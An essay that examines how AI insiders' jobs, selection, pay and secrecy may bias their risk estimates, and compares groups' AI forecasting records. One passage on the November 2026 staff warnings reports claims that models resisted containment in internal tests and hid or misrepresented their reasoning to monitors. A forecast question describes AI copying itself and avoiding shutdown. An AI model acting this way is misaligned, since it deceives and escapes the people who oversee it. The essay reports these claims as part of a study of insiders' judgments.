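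The comparison between AI engineers and the public on climate change is inexact. An ordinary person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, so that person loses nothing by being wrong. An engineer who can delay the release of an unsafe model has more reason to judge the risk correctly.

Professional training may also reduce the influence of values on judgment. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, David Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave legal problems to 253 American judges. Judges with opposing values largely agreed on the answers, while members of the public with opposing values did not. But judges with opposing values still disagreed about risks outside the law, such as climate change. By analogy, AI engineers could be fairly impartial about whether a safety test works but much less so about whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

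The surveys don't show builders sharing a distinct group view. The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between professions in how much AI progress people expected, and company researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had much the same worries as academics. Investors' optimism in the Just Capital surveys swung widely within months. Unless the sample changed, that would be odd for a belief tied to their identity.

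Safety researchers fit the theory better, because their answers in Severin Field's small survey were far from everyone else's. But people who already fear AI may choose to work on safety, and safety researchers also read different papers. We would have to rule out both explanations before treating a gap between professions as evidence of group loyalty.

In an experiment, researchers could show engineers, safety researchers and investors the design of a safety test and ask them to rate it before they learned the result. Half would then learn that the test had found a dangerous flaw in a model, and half that it had found nothing, and everyone would rate the design again. If engineers lowered their ratings after the test found a flaw, and safety researchers lowered theirs after it found nothing, each group might be protecting its beliefs.

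Even that wouldn't be enough, because people can reasonably doubt a test when its result surprises them. The researchers would also need to tell a random subset of participants that their colleagues would see their ratings. Both groups would have the same prior beliefs about AI on average, so a larger shift in ratings among participants who expected colleagues to see them would be evidence of group pressure. To check that people weren't just saying what their colleagues wanted to hear, the researchers could ask them afterwards to bet privately on what a second test would find.

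Job changes offer another test of the theory. If engineers became more worried after joining a safety organisation and less worried after leaving one, their new colleagues might have influenced them, unless the engineers had changed their minds before moving or learned something important in the new job. If people in every profession revised their forecasts by similar amounts after the same event, regardless of whose views it contradicted, that would count against the theory.

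## How closeness, hiring, pay and secrecy shape insider judgments

Pressure from colleagues is one way a job can affect what people say about risk. Insiders also differ from outsiders in how closely they see the technology, why they took their jobs, who pays them and what they are free to say. Any of these differences can raise or lower an insider's estimate of risk.

### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect that engineers trust a technology most, because they understand it, and that people who know nothing about it fear it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, had found a more complicated pattern in the development of guidance systems for American nuclear missiles, the subject of his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990).

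The dispute was over how close to its target a missile would land. Nobody could check this under wartime conditions. Test missiles flew from California to the Marshall Islands, but missiles fired in a war would have flown north over the Arctic. MacKenzie found that people's doubts about the official accuracy figures depended on how far they were from the work that produced the figures.

| Distance from the work | Who | Doubt about accuracy |
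|---|---|---|
| Closest | Engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems | Moderate |
| One step away | Officers and officials who backed missiles and relied on the figures | Low |
| Furthest | Opponents of missiles, including supporters of a rival weapon | High |

On a graph of doubt against distance, the line dips in the middle, and the dip is the trough.

The engineers knew which assumptions lay behind the figures, but some of their doubts could easily get lost before the figures reached anyone else. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of infectious disease modellers, shows one way this happens. Modellers told interviewers that if they were completely open about their uncertainty, policymakers might ignore advice that the modellers thought important. This worry gives experts a reason to sound surer than they are. Collins and Pinch argue more generally in *The Golem at Large* that science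 and technology look simpler in other people's accounts than they do to those in the middle of a dispute.

The opponents had different reasons for their doubts. Barry Goldwater, who ran for president in 1964, had long distrusted missiles and wanted more bombers. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie's observation that people used uncertainty about accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads. They were right that the figures were uncertain, but many of them would have opposed the missiles anyway.

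The trough therefore combines distance with political allegiance, as a university reading group complained in *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). Most of the public is far from AI technology but not committed against it, and the trough gives no clear prediction for such people. MacKenzie also drew the curve as a sketch, so we can't use it to estimate how large the differences in certainty should be.

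### Climate modellers and their models

In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen concluded that scientists who build computer models of the global climate were sometimes worse than users at seeing what was wrong with their models. Lahsen had observed and interviewed the modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. With this conclusion, Lahsen disputed the trough's implication that the people who build a technology should be good judges of its faults.

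Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, reproduces a passage about meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado who wanted a chance to check the models against observations. They complained of a "fortress mentality", and one said the modellers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". This is partly a grievance about access. But someone who has spent years on a model does have reasons not to look for its faults, and a meteorologist who studies real weather every day may notice them sooner.

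Lahsen didn't think climate modellers were unusually gullible, and thought that empirical scientists and theorists in other fields could also confuse their methods with reality. In a comment on the blog Inkstain, she warned that critics could use her study for "a cheap shot against modelers" and agreed that modellers as a whole were well aware of the pitfalls. One modeller quoted in her study said that those who published whatever their model produced, as if they believed it, could easily get a bad name.

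Her other objection was that it's often unclear who is close to a technology. Several teams build a climate model, and someone who writes the ocean part may simply rely on the atmospheric part. AI companies divide work the same way. An engineer who makes training faster may never have studied whether the model deceives people. An outside tester who has spent months trying to catch it doing so is closer to that risk, even though the engineer is closer to the model.

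### Whether AI has a certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey of AI researchers supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. The survey can't show this because it didn't compare how sure people were at different distances from the most advanced systems. It found that researchers worry about many different things, but each researcher could still be certain of their own worries.

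One question did record something like uncertainty. When asked what permission AI companies should need to train models on other people's work, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in an earlier poll, so the group further away was less sure. But having no view on copyright is very different from doubting that a technology works, so this isn't good evidence against the trough either.

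O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Company leaders were then predicting very powerful AI within a few years. The contrast looks like a trough, with committed leaders surer of the technology than researchers were. But most academic researchers had never worked on a frontier model, and that distance may have made them more doubtful. Those who thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI may also have been confident in that prediction.

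A proper study of whether AI has a certainty trough would need to include executives, investors and keen corporate customers as well as researchers. Before a company ran a safety test, each person could give a range they were 90% sure would contain the result. If the trough exists, the executives, investors and customers should give narrower ranges than both the engineers and the critics.

Doubt can also matter when two people's average estimates are the same. Suppose a sales director is sure that a safeguard will fail against 2% of attacks. An engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that it fails against 0.5% and a 20% chance that it fails against 8%. The engineer's average is also 2%:

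0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 8% = 2%

If the company delays any product whose safeguards fail more than 5% of the time, the sales director sees no reason to wait, but the engineer sees a one in five chance that the failure rate is above that limit and would want another test. A survey of only their best estimates would not show this disagreement.

### Who joins and who leaves

AI companies don't employ a random sample of engineers. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build may never apply to one, or may leave after a few years. But a company known for its concern about safety may attract people who are already worried. Either way, the staff's average estimate of AI risk can differ from other engineers' even if no one learned anything about the risk on the job.

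Imagine 1,000 engineers who could work on advanced AI. Of these, 200 put the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, and 800 put it at 2%. An ordinary company hires 5% of the worried engineers and 20% of the others. A company with a reputation for caution hires 30% of the worried engineers and 5% of the others.

| | Worried | Not worried | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 engineers | 200 | 800 | 5.6% |
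| Ordinary company | 10 | 160 | 3.1% |
| Cautious company | 60 | 40 | 12.8% |

A survey of only the first company would suggest that insiders are calmer than their profession, while a survey of only the second would suggest that they are much more alarmed. If the ten worried people at the ordinary company resigned, its average would fall to 2%, even though nobody had changed their mind. Surveys of current staff leave out people who quit in alarm, while collections of resignation letters come almost entirely from them.

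OpenAI and Anthropic may differ in this way. Several OpenAI employees who were worried about safety left to found Anthropic in 2021, which has long presented itself as the most safety-conscious of the large AI developers. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at both companies, compared them when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well but felt locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Recruitment could explain the contrast, but so could what people hear from managers and colleagues after they join.

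Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior people usually see more internal evidence. It may also be because Anthropic was founded by people who feared AI, so its earliest recruits may have been unusually worried, and many of them will be senior by now. Marks was also giving an impression rather than reporting a survey.

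The same puzzle arises outside the companies, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. A company could separate the effect of hiring from that of the work by asking new staff for their estimates on their first day and again a year later, and by following up those who left. High estimates on the first day would mean the company had recruited worried people, while a rise during the year would mean something about the work had probably changed their views.

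Staying in the job also doesn't show that someone thinks the work is safe. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise get ahead. An engineer might put the chance of disaster at 10% but believe that resigning would reduce it by no more than one in a million and would cost them a large salary. That engineer might stay for years while believing that the whole industry should stop.

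### Employers and pay

The best-known evidence that experts' risk judgments vary with their employer comes from toxicology. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the American Society of Toxicology and members of the public about chemicals. The toxicologists put much more weight on the dose, while many laypeople thought any contact with a cancer-causing chemical was dangerous. Among the toxicologists, those who worked in industry saw chemicals as less harmful than those in universities and government did. Later surveys in Canada and Britain found similar differences.

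The industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal experiments are a good guide to human health, except when the experiments showed that a chemical causes cancer. They had the same training as their colleagues elsewhere, but the science left room for disagreement because researchers can't test suspected carcinogens on people. AI researchers have at least as much room for disagreement when they use tests of today's models to predict what later ones will do.

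The surveys don't show that pay caused the difference, since chemical companies may recruit people who already think chemicals are fairly safe. When Frances Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists in the 1980s, she found that those in industry tended to be more politically conservative and less inclined to treat a substance as hazardous. If they held their political views before they were hired, they may already have held their views on chemicals too.

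Experiments can rule this out by assigning the roles at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the documents from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close, and then tried to agree on a settlement.

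| When students learned their role | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the documents | About $18,500 | 28% |
| After reading the documents | About $7,000 | 6% |

The students had good reason to guess honestly, because their guesses affected only their own bonus. Their role apparently changed how they read the evidence, since the gap was much smaller when they read it before learning which side they were on. An engineer who joins a company and then studies its safety tests is in a similar position to the students who learned their role first.

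Professional training doesn't remove the bias. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which working auditors judged whether a company's accounts followed the rules. Those who imagined the company was their client were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. The company wasn't actually paying them, so a real client could well have a larger effect.

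A financial stake can also raise a person's estimate of AI risk. A safety researcher whose salary comes from donors worried about extinction has a reason to read an ambiguous test result as alarming, just as an engineer with company shares has a reason to read it as reassuring. Among AI researchers, differences by employer have been small so far. Company staff in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much, which fits the pattern in the toxicology surveys. But the two groups were about equally likely to say that most people don't understand AI's potential risks. Most AI academics could move to a company for more money, so they may share some of company staff's incentives.

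### Engineers and managers at NASA

People who work for the same employer can disagree just as widely. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the official inquiry. He asked people involved with the shuttle how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew, and described their answers in an appendix to the inquiry's report. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

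He found a similar spread in estimates for the main engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of main engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate about 33 times lower than that of the engineers at NASA, the customer. The consultant, who had the least to lose from a pessimistic answer, gave the highest figure. This looks like the effect employers have on toxicologists, although four estimates are too few to establish a pattern.

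Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying for the programme, which is a seller's motive. Or they may have believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. This second explanation fits the certainty trough, because the managers were committed to the shuttle and relied on other people's technical work.

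NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about one in a million. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance would have been 39%. The engineers were much closer to the truth, but Feynman collected the figures after the first loss, and some engineers might have been more hopeful a year earlier. The record also doesn't show which group was right about the main engines, because a booster rocket caused the first loss and insulating foam caused the second.

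If AI companies resembled NASA, senior managers would be less worried than the people who test the models. Reports from autumn 2026 conflict on whether they are. Marks thought concern rose with seniority, but in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), employees of several leading companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both could be true if the senior people Marks had in mind were researchers rather than executives. An executive may also worry about extinction in general but be too confident about the model the company wants to release next month.

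### What insiders are free to say

Insiders may know more than outsiders about an unreleased model, but their contracts usually forbid them to reveal confidential information. Publishing a personal risk estimate, such as 10%, is therefore safer for an employee than publishing the internal test results behind it. Outsiders then learn what the employee believes but can't check the evidence.

Equity, or part-ownership of the company, can make people even more cautious. Many AI employees receive much of their pay this way, and they can't easily sell shares in a private company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's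 wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from the promise.

Outsiders can misread the silence of former employees as a sign that they have no serious complaints. When former employees fear losing money if they speak out, their silence doesn't show whether they are satisfied or frightened. The same fear makes any warnings they do give stronger evidence that they are sincere, though not that they are right.

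California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act.

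These conditions leave large gaps. The act covers people whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who only trains models may not qualify. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts on social media. And an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may have no specific danger to report.

Secrecy also affects researchers who study insiders. In *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018), MacKenzie recalls that the weapons designers he interviewed could have faced criminal penalties for accidentally revealing classified information. Finance staff risked dismissal, and many financial firms let employees speak to the press only with a public relations officer present. MacKenzie felt that after accepting the weapons designers' help, he couldn't ethically write a book condemning them as warmongers.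 He also found that learning to see the world as his subjects did changed his own views. Journalists and outside testers who depend on AI companies for access may be influenced in the same way.

### The staff warnings of autumn 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, working to make them more capable rather than to look for dangers. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He urged other researchers to speak up too. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

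Two current Anthropic employees then backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human wishes and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

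Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that the typical AI researcher gave in a 2022 survey when asked about losing control of AI. But Hubinger's claim is considerably stronger, because he was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and also covered severe and permanent disempowerment. His team exists to prevent such an outcome, so his estimate may be high partly because people who already worry about it are more likely to join.

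Coxon is hard to dismiss as a lone dissenter, because more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The number of signatures doesn't measure what proportion of staff agreed, because people could decline to sign for many reasons, including fear for their jobs.

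The most specific warnings came in November. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

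Almost all of this came from people whom Mills didn't name, so readers can't check how many worked on the models and how many heard about the tests secondhand. Alarmed people also have more reason to talk to a journalist than satisfied people do. But the companies' replies didn't contradict the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

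### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The simplest version of the marketing charge is that staff were exaggerating the risk to raise the share price. That version is also the easiest to answer, because many people would have to be lying about their beliefs, some of them after quitting.

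In a better version of the argument, the staff are sincere, but the company can still profit from their fears. If a product might one day overpower humanity, investors may conclude that it will soon be able to do most office work. The danger concerns future models, so customers have little reason to stop using the current one. The warnings also make the company look honest, which helps it recruit and influence new laws. On this view, Anthropic only has to hire people who hold such beliefs and let them post what they think, whereas an aircraft maker would quickly silence a safety chief who talked like this.

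Critics voiced a similar suspicion in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. They accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full version that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The main reply is that these beliefs are much older than the share sale. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. The warnings are also risky for a company that is about to sell shares. Lawyers usually want staff to say as little as possible before an offering, because American law restricts what a company may tell investors outside its prospectus. An adviser would be unlikely to have written Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling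 its most important future product. The warnings also reached people who could hurt the business, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If the warnings mainly serve the company | If staff are mainly saying what they believe |
|---|---|---|
| After the share sale | Warnings become rarer or vaguer | Warnings continue while the evidence stays the same |
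| Who gets the blame | Rivals, or the industry in general | The company's own managers too |
| What staff ask for | Measures that cost the company little | Measures that would delay its own products |
| When warnings start to cost sales | The company discourages them | Staff go on warning, anonymously if necessary |

For ordinary staff, the evidence so far mostly supports the second column. Mills published the anonymous accounts after Anthropic went public, and the sources complained that executives might put profits before safety. Coxon criticised his own employer as harshly as its rival. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, which would hurt any company that depends on selling better ones.

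The case of the companies' leaders is less clear. An industry-wide slowdown would cost Anthropic and OpenAI some growth, but it could also protect their lead over smaller competitors. Both companies paused some training to investigate their models' break-ins, yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Its leaders may sincerely fear the technology and still expect to profit from that fear. Losing sales would be the best test of the charge against them, but as of November neither company had publicly lost much business over the warnings.

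The reply to the marketing charge also implies that insiders' estimates contain less inside information than their job titles suggest. If Hubinger and others have held roughly the same view for years, they didn't form it by watching the latest unreleased models. A well-read outsider could have reached the same figure from published arguments. The anonymous accounts from November are different because they describe how particular models behaved in tests that outsiders haven't seen. If the companies published those tests, outsiders could judge the evidence for themselves instead of guessing at the motives of the people who described it.

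## Which groups have forecast AI accurately

We can also judge people by their past forecasts, which doesn't require guessing at their motives. We can't yet check most predictions of AI disaster, but we can now check some of the forecasts that experts, superforecasters and members of the public made about what AI would be able to do.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

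The Brier score also rewards people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a new model will pass a coding test and a 30% chance that its developer will release it by June. The model passes, but the developer doesn't release it by then.

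- Coding test: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Release: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Average: 0.065

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the analyst did well, but a good score on only two forecasts could easily be luck. One surprise also doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time.

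### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They refined their forecasts over four stages, alone and in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations of the forecasts.

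The institute also wanted to reward accuracy, but it couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right. For dates after 2030, it asked people to predict the other participants' forecasts and rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring.

| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
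| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

*Source: a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute.*

The institute counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The experts' figures come from only about 30 people. These were the forecasts after months of discussion, and the experts still thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. (The 6% and 1% that people sometimes quote from the tournament are for extinction from any cause.)

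Some critics suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments, so the institute tested this in a second project. Its research director describes the work in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The project recruited 22 people with more extreme views. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates hardly changed.

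The project also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. After allowing for how likely each event was, Karger's team expected even the most informative one to close only about 1 point of the 25-point gap.

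The worried group and the sceptics were closer on some questions than in their headline forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. Comparing past forecasts is one possible way to settle that.

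### Who was right by 2025

By mid-2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four questions about AI progress, the experts gave higher probabilities to what happened than the superforecasters did.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
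|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

*Source: Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.*

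The experts did better than the superforecasters, giving these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability on average. But if we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, both groups did far worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.25. The experts averaged 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. This comparison is rough because three of the questions asked people to predict a test score rather than whether something would happen.

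The four questions also aren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who underestimated that would probably have gotten all four wrong.

Experts may have done better than superforecasters on AI because they expect faster technological progress in general, rather than because they knew more. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

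Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This result covers every subject, so we can't tell from it how much worse the public was on AI.

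Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about 1 standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. This gain was more than five times the accuracy gap between groups.

Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, also beat the typical individual. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Forecasters therefore did well overall in this tournament partly by expecting little change, which was wrong for AI.

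### Forecasts since 2025

Later forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's regular survey, were also often too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3 of them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

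Another LEAP question allows a comparison with the public. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026, the record for tasks that AI completed 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast what the record would be at the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters.

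On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast was already too low, with more than seven months of the year left. The record can only rise, so superforecasters will have come closest if it ends the year at 3.5 hours or more. But the three forecasts were so similar that coming closest would be weak evidence of understanding AI best, and some people may have answered after seeing METR's result.

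Superforecasters underestimated AI the most in 2022, and they have since changed their views more than the other groups. LEAP participants rated how important AI would be by 2040, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Willingness to revise could help explain why superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on METR's test, although LEAP's superforecasters may not be the same people as in the tournament.

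### The Riemann hypothesis

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve another or "substantially assist" in solving it. The median expert forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

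Superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same answer for 2030 (20.5% and 20.4%), and LEAP reports that the public's forecasts were largely similar. Experts disagreed much more with each other than with these groups. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several checking programs accepted it, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

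Even so, the forecasts may not be scored for years, because of the question's exact terms. Murphy and colleagues require two things for a "yes":

1. Credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI.
2. For a solution by people with AI's help, agreement from most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

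In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the announcement of a formally verified proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance". That description might count as the report LEAP requires. But the institute also stood by its prize rules, which require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

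If LEAP waits for the prize, the answer for 2027 will be "no", because the proof would have had to appear in print by the end of 2025. The answer for 2030 could still be "yes" if Alpöge publishes by the end of 2028. So someone who expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but had read the rules could have correctly given a very low probability for 2027. Some of the low forecasts for 2030 may also reflect the rules more than doubts about AI.

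Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that the company might solve a Millennium problem within a year and a half. Other forecasters dismissed such statements as coming from people with "vested interests".

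The Riemann proof came from a different company, about four months after the period Hassabis had mentioned. In September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute had also acknowledged claims of a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In this case, a seller's prediction was a better guide than the median expert's. We can't conclude that sellers generally forecast well, because forecasters remember the bold statements that came close and nobody has scored company leaders on a fixed list of questions.

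### Outside checks on Anthropic's estimates

Company statements about the present can also be wrong, and outsiders usually can't check them. METR has had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence on how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

In the first review, in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this danger. The report relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's models were being used. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and its wording, and because earlier METR research had shown that it's hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Working inside a company evidently doesn't make people good at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

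In its next report, published in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. It was less certain in the version that METR saw in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a true figure above 2 "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

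The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but readers of the public version would have been more confident than the company's own staff that it was below 2. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing the models it expected to build.

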